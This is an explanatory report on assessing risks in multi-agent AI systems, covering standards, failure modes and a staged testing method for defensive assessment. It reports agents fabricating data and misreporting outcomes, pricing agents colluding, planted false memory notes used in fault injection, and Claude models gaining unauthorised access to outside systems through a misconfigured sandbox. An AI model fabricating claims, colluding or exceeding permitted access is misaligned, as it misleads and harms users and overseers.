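# Multi-agent AI risk assessment and the absence of mature standards

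## What would a mature standard for multi-agent risk assessment contain?

Multi-agent risk assessment means working out what can go wrong when several AI agents act on each other's outputs, how likely and serious each failure is, and whether the organisation running the agents can accept it. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a booking form, and observes the result. A multi-agent system has two or more agents linked so that one can affect another's information or actions. The link may be a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both can edit. The agents may be copies of a single design.

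Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, give an everyday example. A contractor asks the company chatbot for a flight to Sydney the following week, with two nights in a hotel near a conference. The chatbot can look up the dates and the venue, and it passes a plain-text request to a second agent that makes the bookings. The request is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with what is usually right for this company's travellers, who are mostly executives leaving from head office, so it buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Testing each agent separately would have missed the error, because the chatbot's request was accurate and the ticket was valid.

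Computer scientists have studied multi-agent systems for decades, but work on assessing the risks of language-model agents in groups is recent. A reasonable starting date is February 2025, when *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, observed that developers were testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact, and called for new methods of evaluation. In July the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), which covers systems in which one organisation controls every agent. The report called multi-agent risk assessment "a nascent field with emerging principles but no mature standards". The institute's second report, the source of the travel example, came out in August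 2026 and extended the analysis to agents that belong to different organisations. It still listed standards for evaluating multi-agent systems among the things the field lacks.

### The steps of a risk assessment

The vocabulary comes from general risk management. The ISO 31000 standard, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Risk treatment is a separate step that follows assessment.

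The travel assistant shows how the steps differ. In identification, the company lists the failure modes, the specific ways the system can fail. One entry would be "the booking agent guesses a missing detail". In analysis, the company finds out how often this happens and what it costs. Suppose it sends 500 sample requests through the two linked agents and 15 end in a wrong ticket, at an average loss of $400. In evaluation, the company decides whether a 3% error rate with that average loss is acceptable. eCampusOntario's *ISO 31000:2018*, a chapter in an open textbook, describes this step as applying risk criteria to determine scale, significance and priority, so the company needs such criteria. If the risk is not acceptable, the company moves on to treatment. It might replace the plain-text request with a form that has compulsory fields for airport and cabin class, and make the booking agent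 stop and ask whenever a field is empty. It should then run the 500 requests again because, as ISO notes, a control may not have the intended effect.

A failure mode becomes a risk only once someone estimates its likelihood and severity. The same failure mode, such as guessing a missing detail, would be a much more serious risk in a system that orders medicines than in a lower-stakes system.

The word "evaluation" causes confusion here, as Reid and colleagues pointed out in 2025. AI developers use it for measuring how well a model or system performs, which in ISO's terms is part of analysis. A developer who reports good evaluation results may therefore not have decided whether the risk is acceptable. The 2025 report also stops after analysis, on the grounds that acceptability depends on the particular deployment and on how much risk the organisation is willing to run. That is reasonable for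 a toolkit, but a standard would have to define how much risk is acceptable.

ISO 31000 does not provide such a standard either. It covers any type of risk in any industry, so an organisation could follow it and still have to invent every test for its agents. A revision was at committee-draft stage on 1 March 2026, according to *Risk management*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS).

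### What counts as a standard

HZN, the Croatian standards institute, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use, and other official bodies use much the same definition. ANSI (2022), the American standards institute, distinguishes voluntary standards from mandatory technical regulations, as the World Trade Organization's rules on technical barriers to trade do, and notes that people often confuse the two.

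News reports use the word "standard" even more broadly, to cover guidance, technical protocols, laws and private certification schemes. The differences are easier to see if all of them apply to the same two travel agents.

- A technical protocol would fix the format in which the chatbot passes the departure airport to the booking agent. It makes the connection work and is silent on whether the pair is safe. Web Bot Auth, a method by which an agent can identify itself to a website, is of this type.
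- Guidance would advise the company to use such a format and to test the agents together. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, is guidance: a company can follow it, but nobody can formally certify that it has.
- A standard would set out, in terms agreed through a recognised body, how to run the test or what the result must show.
- A law would oblige the company to control the risk, perhaps without saying how. The EU's AI Act is the best-known example.
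- A private certification scheme would offer the company a certificate for meeting requirements that the scheme's owner wrote. AIUC-1, a scheme for AI agents, is one.

The categories overlap. Lawmakers can give a voluntary standard legal weight by referring to it, as the EU does with its harmonised standards, and a standards body can adopt a protocol. ISO 31000 is a formal standard, but its title includes the word "Guidelines" and organisations cannot be certified against it. In their 2026 glossary, Reid and colleagues list AIUC-1, two ISO standards and the voluntary risk framework from the US standards institute NIST under the single heading "Standards". That grouping suits their purpose of naming outside frameworks that an assessor might check a system against, but the differences matter a good deal to a company that wants to know whether a certificate will satisfy its regulator.

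### Five tests of maturity

A formal standard can still be of little use to an assessor, for example if it only defines terms. The five tests below are a way to judge whether a standard for multi-agent risk assessment is mature. They were developed for this report and have no official standing.

1. There is an agreed definition of the system's boundary. Two assessors looking at the same deployment should draw the same line around it and include the same agents, tools, shared data and outside parties. Even the travel assistant raises doubts, since the hotel's booking desk may have an agent of its own. The line can also move, because agents and links may change while the system is running.

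2. There is a repeatable test procedure. A second team that follows the instructions should get roughly the same result as the first. Language-model agents behave partly at random, and a system that starts twice from the same state can finish in different places, so the procedure has to fix the number of runs and the way to report the spread.

3. There is evidence that the tests are valid. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure and predicts behaviour in deployment. Repeatability does not supply it. If every sample request happened to mention the departure airport, the company would get the same clean result each time and never see the failure. Hammond and colleagues asked for studies of exactly this, the match between tests and real deployments. The formal definition of a standard points the same way: a note in HZN's text adds that standards should rest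 on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience".

4. There is a threshold for acceptance, fixed before the testing starts. It need not be one number for every system. As Reid and colleagues observe, an organisation may tolerate a higher failure rate where the potential harm is minor. A standard could set several levels, or a method for deriving the level from the stakes.

5. There are independent assessors able to check compliance. They need to be separate from the developer and the deployer, competent in the test procedure, and in a position to see the whole system. Some recognised authority also has to stand behind their verdict, or it is only a consultant's opinion.

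Aviation shows what it looks like when most of this is in place. Under US rules, the maker of an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats has to show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds. The boundary is clear: the aircraft at its maximum seating capacity, with the required crew. The procedure is detailed enough for another team to repeat. It takes place in darkness, with no more than half of the exits in use, and the rules prescribe the mix of ages and sexes among the volunteers. The threshold is 90 seconds, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether the manufacturer has met it. (Here the requirement sits in law and not in a voluntary standard, which is common where lives are at stake.)

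The test's weak point is its validity. The volunteers have to be in normal health, and critics have long objected that real passengers include the frail, the disabled and people who stop for their bags. A mature field can therefore still have a disputed test, but its critics can say which condition is unrealistic and propose a change to it. Assessors of AI agents don't yet have a particular test that they can criticize in this way.

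### Three tiers of governance

The five tests assume that somebody can carry them out. For agents, that depends on who controls them, and the three tiers in the 2026 Gradient report are the most useful account of this. The tiers are an analytical scheme, not an official classification, and each is based on the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which commissioned the report, states in its summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), that which controls are available and who can apply them depend entirely on how much governance the agents share, not on their architecture, task or scale.

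Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The travel assistant belongs in this tier as long as both agents are the company's own. Renting the underlying model from a vendor does not change the tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the company and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent. The company can run both agents together in a sandbox, a closed copy of the working environment. It can also read both sets of logs and rewrite the handoff between the agents without asking anyone.

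Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment and accept common rules. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. In their example of how this can go wrong with agents, a company sends a procurement agent into an online marketplace to buy server hardware from suppliers' agents, with authority to spend up to $20,000. Days into the negotiation, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company can repair its own agent but cannot cancel the sale by itself, so its practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

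Testing is divided in the same way. The buyer cannot inspect the suppliers' agents or load them into its sandbox, so testing the whole system requires a joint exercise, preferably in an environment the marketplace provides. If that isn't possible, the buyer can build stand-in suppliers and test against them, but the results will be only as good as the buyer's guesses about how the real ones work.

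Open environments have no common authority. OpenClaw, an open-source agent-building framework released in January 2026, gave ordinary users agents that could check in for flights and deal with customer-service systems across the open web, with no register of acceptable counterparties. A company whose service agent meets a counterparty agent (one run by somebody else) may not know who runs it, or even that it is an agent. The company can restrict what its own agent is able to do and test that agent against hostile stand-ins, but it cannot test the counterparty agent. Even if it could, one demonstration would prove that the agent has a capability, but no number of tests would prove that it lacks one it has a reason to hide. If a failure spreads among many such agents, no single party can halt it.

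Reid and colleagues describe the tier as the deployer's choice, since an organisation enters a federated or open environment by deciding to operate there. Their own warning about customer-facing systems is hard to reconcile with this. A company may build a service agent for human customers and class the system as singular. If a customer then sends an agent instead of typing, the system contains an agent that the company does not govern, even though the company did not decide to allow this and may not have noticed. An assessor would have to check the tier again during operation, much as with the boundary.

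The tier determines whom a standard's requirements can address. For a singular system, a single document that places duties on one organisation could in principle meet all five tests. A federated system would also need duties for the operator of the shared environment, such as hosting joint tests and enforcing the rules of participation. In an open environment, a standard would fail the first test because nobody can list the agents that belong to the system, and it could cover little more than the company's own side of each encounter.

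## Why can a system fail when each of its agents passes its own tests?

When a company tests a single agent, the tester chooses the agent's inputs. Once the company links that agent to others, the other agents produce its inputs, and the earlier test may not have covered them. The travel request that left out the departure airport was one such input.

A more thorough tester could have added such requests, so some system failures result from gaps in the testing of one component. Other failures occur without any faulty component. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, repeats an old point from safety engineering that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed.

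### Two ways of sorting the failures

The Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and colleagues sorts multi-agent failures by the agents' incentives. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other's interests or someone else's. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete or check one another. In 2025, Reid and colleagues instead described six failure modes by how they arise in systems with a single owner.

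| Failure mode (Gradient Institute, 2025) | What happens | Nearest group in the Cooperative AI Foundation report |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's error becomes the next agent's input | Miscoordination, loosely |
| Inter-agent communication failures | A message loses or changes its meaning | Miscoordination |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs | No close match |
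| Conformity bias | Agents adopt and reinforce each other's errors | No close match |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another knows or will do | Miscoordination |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Each agent pursues its own target and the organisation loses | All three |

Five of the six modes can occur without conflicting goals, which makes them useful for assessing an in-house system. Each also gives an assessor something specific to look for. The three incentive groups are less specific, but they also apply to a marketplace where the agents have different owners.

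The lists are still changing. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues reclassified monoculture and conformity bias as "risk factors", conditions that make a failure called false consensus more likely, and added leakage of private context. Two assessors using different editions could file the same incident under different headings.

### Errors passed down a chain

Take a task that passes through five agents in turn, each of which does its part correctly 98% of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody repairs any, the task succeeds only when all five stages succeed:

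0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

About one run in ten fails, even though all five agents would pass a test that required a 95% success rate from each. With 20 stages, the system's success rate falls to about 67%.

A later agent may repair an earlier agent's error or build on it. Reid and colleagues give an invented example from manufacturing in which the error grows. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". Three other agents then act on that figure, each doing what its own tests would have required. A purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, a planning agent moves workers off other products, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states.

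*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured how often later agents correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. In each pipeline, a planner proposed an answer, an executor could see that answer while working on the task, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro in these roles on 673 multiple-choice questions about programming, logic and general exam subjects. The correct answers were known, so Barrak could record every time an agent made either change.

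Depending on the model and its role, agents repaired an error in 1.3% to 10% of runs and spoiled a correct answer in 0.25% to 1.9%. Reid and colleagues concluded from these results that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors, which is probably too pessimistic. The figures in Barrak's tables are consistent only if the percentages are shares of all runs on the exam questions, including the many with no error to repair. On those questions the planners made 377 errors in 2,104 runs, and 228 final answers were wrong, so the later stages removed about 40% of the errors on balance. On the logic questions they removed only about a tenth, so the repair rate on one kind of task is a poor guide to the rate on another.

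Adding stages to a pipeline can also greatly reduce accuracy. Gemini alone answered 99.2% of the programming questions correctly. When its answers went to Claude and then to GPT-4o in a loosely connected pipeline, the final score was 71.7%. This was close to the 69.3% GPT-4o scored alone, so the pipeline had in effect replaced Gemini's performance with GPT-4o's.

### Misread handoffs

A handoff can go wrong even when neither agent does anything its own test would count as an error. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, an agent managing a power grid during a blackout reports that a substation is "stable". This is true in the engineering sense, because the substation is no longer about to fail, but it can't yet carry a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. They do, and the surge causes a second,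 worse blackout.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the usual source for how common such failures are. Its dataset contains 1,642 traces, or step-by-step records of runs, from seven software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Human experts helped develop a list of 14 failure modes, which a language model then used to label traces at scale. Of the failures, 44.2% came from system design (such as badly specified roles), 32.3% arose between agents, and 23.5% were failures to verify the result.

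The middle figure, often quoted as "one in three", is a share of the failures, not of the runs, so it doesn't mean that a third of tasks go wrong at a handoff. Other subsets of the data in the same paper give different shares. The group includes problems between agents, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification, but it also includes drifting off the task and acting against stated reasoning, which an agent working alone can do.

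That study used models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and nobody appears to have repeated the count with current ones. The closest thing to an update is *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026), which recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiation. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent acted for a separate person or organisation, ran in its own sealed environment with private documents, and could reach the other agents only by message.

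Agents often failed to hand off information because they never contacted each other. They had a directory of the other agents, but mostly used it only when they were told in the task that another agent held a missing document. In one antitrust case, the lead agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", when an agent it had not contacted had the report. In other runs, the lead agent filed its work before the others had replied, and this happened more often in larger teams.

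Shekkizhar and colleagues identified 20 failure modes this way but did not report rates for them. They also ran each model in only one company's agent software, so the effects of model and software are hard to separate. The study is good evidence that these failures still occur with recent models, but it doesn't show whether they have become rarer since 2025.

### False consensus

Companies often add agents as a safeguard, for example by having three agents answer a question and taking the majority answer. If each agent is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.1%. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time, which is almost three quarters fewer errors than a single agent makes. But if all three agents are always wrong on the same questions,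 the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the company pays for three agents to get the reliability of one. Every vote is also unanimous, which can make the answers seem more reliable than they are.

Real models' errors are partly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. This matters for voting because wrong agents can form a majority only if they choose the same answer. On the 71-model leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the 349-model leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

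The 60% figure comes from the 71 models, although it is sometimes attributed to all 350 or so. It covers only the questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it can't be used directly in the voting calculation.

Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair from different developers, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. An organisation that upgrades all its voting models may get fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be less independent.

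*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a figure closer to what the voting calculation needs. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. For human forecasters it is usually 0.1 to 0.3. As a rough illustration, assume that the three voters share one error 77% of the time and are independent otherwise. The majority is then wrong 0.77 × 10% + 0.23 × 2.8% = 8.3% of the time, so most of the benefit of voting has gone. (Forecasting errors are a matter of degree and votes are not, so the real figure could be quite different.)

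Discussion before a vote can remove the agents' independence. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, which also makes them likely to move towards the views of other agents. Each agent that moves adds to the pressure on the rest. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting exercise in which a round of mutual criticism eliminated a correct minority view. In another of its cases, agents working in sequence produced a confident probability from little evidence because no later agent checked what the first had found.

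The AI Village, a public experiment by the research initiative AI Digest, produced an example in 2025. Agents from several companies each had a computer and a memory file that they wrote themselves, and they shared a group chat. Their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 referred to a 93-person mailing list that did not exist and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them it had never existed.

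The likely reason is that one agent made the data up "and then you all recorded it to your memory", according to a staff message in *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, AI Digest's timeline of the project. After that, every agent that checked its notes found what looked like confirmation. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents themselves and the help desk. The party did take place, with 23 guests.

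The problem has continued with newer models. Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer, followed the project as it grew to 27 agents. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a campaign in which the agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, sent a polite and probably automated refusal. The agents recorded the refusal as evidence of interest, and by the end of the campaign they were telling people that the charity used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

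### Leaks between users

An agent that serves several people has to keep track of who may see what, and a second agent makes this harder. Suppose that in the travel example, an employee asks the chatbot for an aisle seat because of a recent operation. The chatbot passes the request and the reason to the booking agent, which saves both in its notes to speed up later bookings. When a colleague planning a team trip asks about everyone's seating preferences, the booking agent answers from its notes and reveals the operation.

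The chatbot had permission to send the request, and the booking agent had permission to read its own notes, but the condition that the information was only for this booking got lost. A privacy test of the chatbot would have found nothing, because the chatbot never dealt with the colleague. Reid and colleagues call this context leakage. They trace it partly to developers training language models for conversations with a single user, which leaves the models unreliable when a conversation holds data that only some of the parties may see.

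In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, agents tended to paste in a whole file when a single fact would have been enough. One such file contained private contact keys alongside the consent information that the other agent needed. Buying agents routinely revealed their principal's spending policy to the seller. These leaks were between organisations, but sending whole files could cause the same harm between two customers of one company.

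Leaks are also easy to miss when a test covers only the outcome. In a simulated dispute over a service failure, the customer's agent and the vendor's agent both filed a settlement of $24,000. The result passed all ten checks, but the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct because it had disclosed confidential details about the cause of the failure.

### Collusion and feedback between organisations

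Agents with different owners can fail in all the ways above, and they have more reason to be cautious, because a false statement from a counterparty agent may be a tactic. Yet Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes noticed a contradiction but didn't act on it. A shopping agent saw that a merchant's promise to restock in 18 days conflicted with a warehouse list showing units available, but it still gave up on the purchase. Unless the shared system checks agents' claims, the least reliable agent determines how reliable the group is.

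Agents can collude without anyone making an error. Suppose two sellers each instruct a pricing agent to maximise profit. If each agent matches the other's price cuts within seconds, neither gains by cutting, and both can settle on a high price without exchanging a message. In its own seller's tests, each agent follows instructions and makes a profit. Neither seller's tests include the buyers, who pay the higher price.

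It remains unclear how likely this is with current models. In simulated markets run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, no model colluded unless its prompt encouraged it. With such a prompt, some of the models acting for buyers colluded in almost every market, while others consistently refused. This is mildly reassuring, but a company can't see the prompt that a competitor has given its agent. Reid and colleagues also expect problems of mixed motives to be worst where agents interact long enough to adapt to each other, and a run that ends when one task is complete gives them little time to adapt.

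Feedback between agents can also make a system fail. The classic case involved much simpler software than language-model agents. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering a textbook on fruit flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper, while the other program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.27, and it reached more than $23 million before somebody stepped in. Either rule would have been harmless against a competitor with a fixed price, which is how a seller would probably have tested it. The price kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, which neither seller could have calculated without knowing the other's multiplier.

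Language-model agents can produce less regular versions of this failure, even inside one company. Reid and colleagues imagine an inventory agent that must keep products in stock and a cash-flow agent that must keep money from being tied up in unsold goods. The inventory agent raises its orders, and the cash-flow agent delays them. The inventory agent then marks every order as critical, so the cash-flow agent requires the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000. The inventory agent responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. A stable arrangement can also break down when one agent changes, so Reid and colleagues say that any agent needs retesting after a software update. When the agents belong to different organisations, one organisation may not learn that the other has made an update.

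### How much of this is poor engineering?

A sceptic could accept most of these cases and still doubt that they call for a new kind of risk assessment. System design problems were the largest group of failures in Cemri and colleagues' data, and two changes to the design of existing systems raised their success by 9.4% and 15.6%. In the AI Village, AI Digest blamed much of the trouble on o3, which made things up far more often than the other agents, and suspected that the search for a venue would have gone better if a Claude model had been in charge.

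Barrak's results support the same view. A structured handoff, in which each agent receives the previous one's work in a fixed, checked format, raised an all-Claude pipeline's score on the programming questions from 61.4% to 97.6%. It also brought the pipeline that had lost Gemini's correct answers back up to 99.2%. A few combinations scored lower with it, by at most 2.3 percentage points. But Gemini alone came within about a percentage point of the best pipeline on all three sets of questions, and the structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model.

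*ToMAS* (2026), a paper on how well agents track what other agents know, reviews earlier studies and concludes that simpler systems generally outperform multi-agent ones on the same budget. Many companies seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry representatives in 2026 and found that few organisations deliberately built systems of connected agents. Those that did, in customer service for example, often had only one agent active at a time and passed on the customer's original request in full, which makes misunderstandings unlikely.

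So the sceptical view is right about a large part of the problem, especially misread handoffs and errors that start with a weak agent. Better models also make chains more reliable. If each of the five stages were 99.8% reliable instead of 98%, the whole chain would succeed 99% of the time. But if the company then gave its agents 50-stage tasks, the success rate would fall back to about 90%.

Structured handoffs also miss some errors. A form with compulsory fields would have caught the missing departure airport but not the manufacturer's forecast, because 105,000 is a valid quantity. It could easily have accepted "stable" as the state of the substation too.

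Models would probably still share errors as they improve, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers. Mixing models from different companies helps less than one would hope. Leaks can also continue, because each step may be within the permissions of the agent that takes it. Kozobarich expects improved models to make fewer obvious mistakes but sees no reason why groups of them would stop treating agreement as evidence.

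Failures that come from the agents' goals are the hardest to fix through engineering. The two booksellers' programs had no bugs, and a more capable pricing agent might tacitly collude with its competitor sooner. If one organisation owns all the agents, it can rewrite their conflicting targets, as the company with the inventory and cash-flow agents could. When the agents belong to different organisations, each owner can change only its own.

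## How are multi-agent systems assessed now?

Assessors combine controlled tests of the connected agents with records of what the agents do in real work. The Gradient Institute's 2025 report is probably the most complete public account of how to do this, at least for an organisation that controls every agent. It has no fixed list of tests, so the assessor chooses tests that suit the system and must show that the results support the decision to deploy.

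### Why the method centres on validity

Reid and colleagues built the method around validity because assessors lack established norms and nobody understands language models well enough to predict their behaviour from their design. Experience with people can also mislead assessors. A manager can reasonably expect a good physicist to be competent at mathematics, but a model may do well at one and badly at the other. The usefulness of a test result therefore depends on how well assessors can argue that it applies to deployment.

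As an example, an internal IT help desk might use three agents. An intake agent reads and classifies each employee's ticket, a diagnosis agent works out what needs to change, and an account agent resets passwords and grants access to software. All three read and write a shared ticket history. Reid and colleagues noted in 2026 that companies already use agents for this kind of work, but the three-agent design and its figures are hypothetical. The 2025 report distinguishes five kinds of validity, and each raises a different question about the help desk.

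| Kind of validity | General question | Question for the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tests cover the relevant cases? | Do the sample tickets include contractors, vague requests and two employees with the same name? |
| Criterion | Do the results match a trusted measure or real outcomes? | Do scores in testing predict the share of real tickets that the agents resolve correctly? |
| Construct | Does the measure capture what the assessor cares about? | Does a closed ticket mean that the employee's problem is gone? |
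| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Can agents that handle neatly typed tickets cope with screenshots and forwarded emails? |
| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a wrong result? | Who could get into the payroll system if a good score hid a fault? |

Construct validity is easy to get wrong with groups of agents. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. One measure of coordination was the share of proposed code changes that were merged into the shared program. Groups running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes and merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but a second measure, the amount of code that agents wrote in each other's files, showed that these agents had avoided conflicts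 by hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 did well on both measures. All the games were bad, so neither measure captured whether a group could make something worth playing.

### Simulation

The method has four stages: simulation, sandboxed testing, a pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage exposes more people and systems to a possible failure. If a stage's results conflict with earlier ones, the organisation should find out why before continuing.

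Reid and colleagues call simulation the "workhorse" of testing before deployment. An agent's next step depends on everything it has seen so far, so single prompts can't reproduce a ticket that goes back and forth six times. The help desk's simulation needs all three agents, with the models, prompts and tools they will have in deployment, and a working imitation of the ticket system, the shared history and the permission checks. If the company rewords a prompt or adds a tool, it is in effect testing a different agent.

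Suppose the company decides that no more than 0.5% of tickets may end with access going to the wrong person. It writes 1,500 different tickets, and the error occurs 12 times, a rate of 0.8%. Because a simulation is simpler than real life, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. With a factor of 3, the estimate for deployment is 2.4%, so the help desk doesn't go on to the next stage. The company finds in the logs that the diagnosis agent passed on only a name, and the account agent chose the wrong one of two people who shared it. The company makes the employee number compulsory and writes 1,500 new tickets, and none of them ends with access going to the wrong person.

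That result is still not good enough. Multiplying an observed failure rate of zero by the safety factor of 3 gives zero, so the company should use the highest rate consistent with the test. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 1,500 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.2%. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate in simulation is below 0.2%. Multiplying that by 3 gives 0.6%, which is over the limit. Another 300 clean runs would bring it down to 0.5%. The calculation assumes the runs are independent, and the result depends heavily on the safety factor, which is a matter of judgement.

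As a baseline for interpreting its figures, the company can give the same tickets to a single agent that has all the tools, and compare both sets of results with the human help desk's record. If the single agent does equally well, the company has little reason to accept the risks of handoffs between agents.

Another of Anthropic's experiments shows that the comparison has to be made under the same conditions. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266, using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its finds were in code the separate agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, Anthropic judged the two methods roughly equal. Only 12 flaws turned up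 in both searches, so a developer would find more by using both methods.

### Sandbox tests and fault injection

In the sandbox, the help desk's agents use the company's real software on a copy of its staff directory, and nothing they do affects a live account. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, mainly happens at this stage. A rare failure could take thousands of tickets to appear in ordinary runs, so it is usually quicker to insert an error at a chosen point and follow what happens, a technique called fault injection.

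| Where | Fault that the testers insert | Acceptable response | Result that stops the help desk from going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | The diagnosis agent's message lacks the employee number | The account agent asks for it | The account agent guesses |
| Memory | The ticket history contains a false note that a manager approved the request | The account agent checks the approval system | The account agent grants access because of the note |
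| Tool | The staff directory returns an old record or no answer | The agent tries again, then passes the ticket to a technician | The agent acts on the old record or reports a success that didn't happen |

The testers also measure how far each fault spreads. In the factory example, where a forecasting agent misread 10,500 units as 105,000, Reid and colleagues propose inserting the wrong number into a sandbox and adding up the cost of the extra materials, overtime and shipping. The testers then give the resulting plans to a human manager and time how long the manager takes to trace them back to the wrong number. At the help desk, the equivalent measures would be the number of accounts changed and the time a technician needs to find the false note.

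Privacy tests need to run for as long as real conversations do. Yang and colleagues, cited in the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, found that models become much worse at withholding information in long interactions. A help desk that keeps one employee's medical details private for three messages may reveal them after thirty. Testers should look for leaks in the agents' messages to each other, the shared history, and replies to employees.

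The company also has to check that the sandbox is closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the open internet.

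Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the red team independent of the developers, who have deadlines to meet. If that isn't possible, the red team's rewards should depend on how thoroughly it tests the system.

### Pilot and full deployment

When the help desk responds acceptably to every fault and stays within the error limit, the company can start a pilot. It might serve 50 employees in one office, with a technician approving every change of access. The pilot is the first check of the simulation's predictions against real tickets. If the company expected at most 0.5% of tickets to go wrong and 4% do, it should stop the pilot, even if the technician caught every mistake. If real tickets contain something that the invented ones lacked, such as a photograph of an error message, the company can add it to the simulation and repeat the earlier tests.

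Close supervision can also hide the failures that a pilot is supposed to reveal, because technicians tend to fix a bad handoff and move on. The company should therefore record the agents' original proposals before anyone corrects them.

The logs soon become too long for people to read in full, so many organisations use a separate language model as a judge, for example to flag conversations in which one agent misunderstood another. Reid and colleagues advise checking the judge against human readers on a sample from the same system, and checking again whenever the agents, their tasks or the judge changes. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the judge because, if 4 conversations in a sample of 200 contain a misunderstanding, a judge that never flags anything is 98% accurate. The organisation needs to know how many of the 4 the judge found.

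Agents' written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. If the account agent writes in its notes that it checked an approval, the assessor should look for a record of that check in the approval system's log.

If the pilot's results agree with the earlier ones, the company can open the help desk to all staff while it keeps monitoring known failures. It also needs a way to learn about unknown ones, such as a button for employees to report strange results. The error rate at launch becomes the new baseline, and the company should test the system again if the rate rises above it or if any agent changes.

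### Testing the controls

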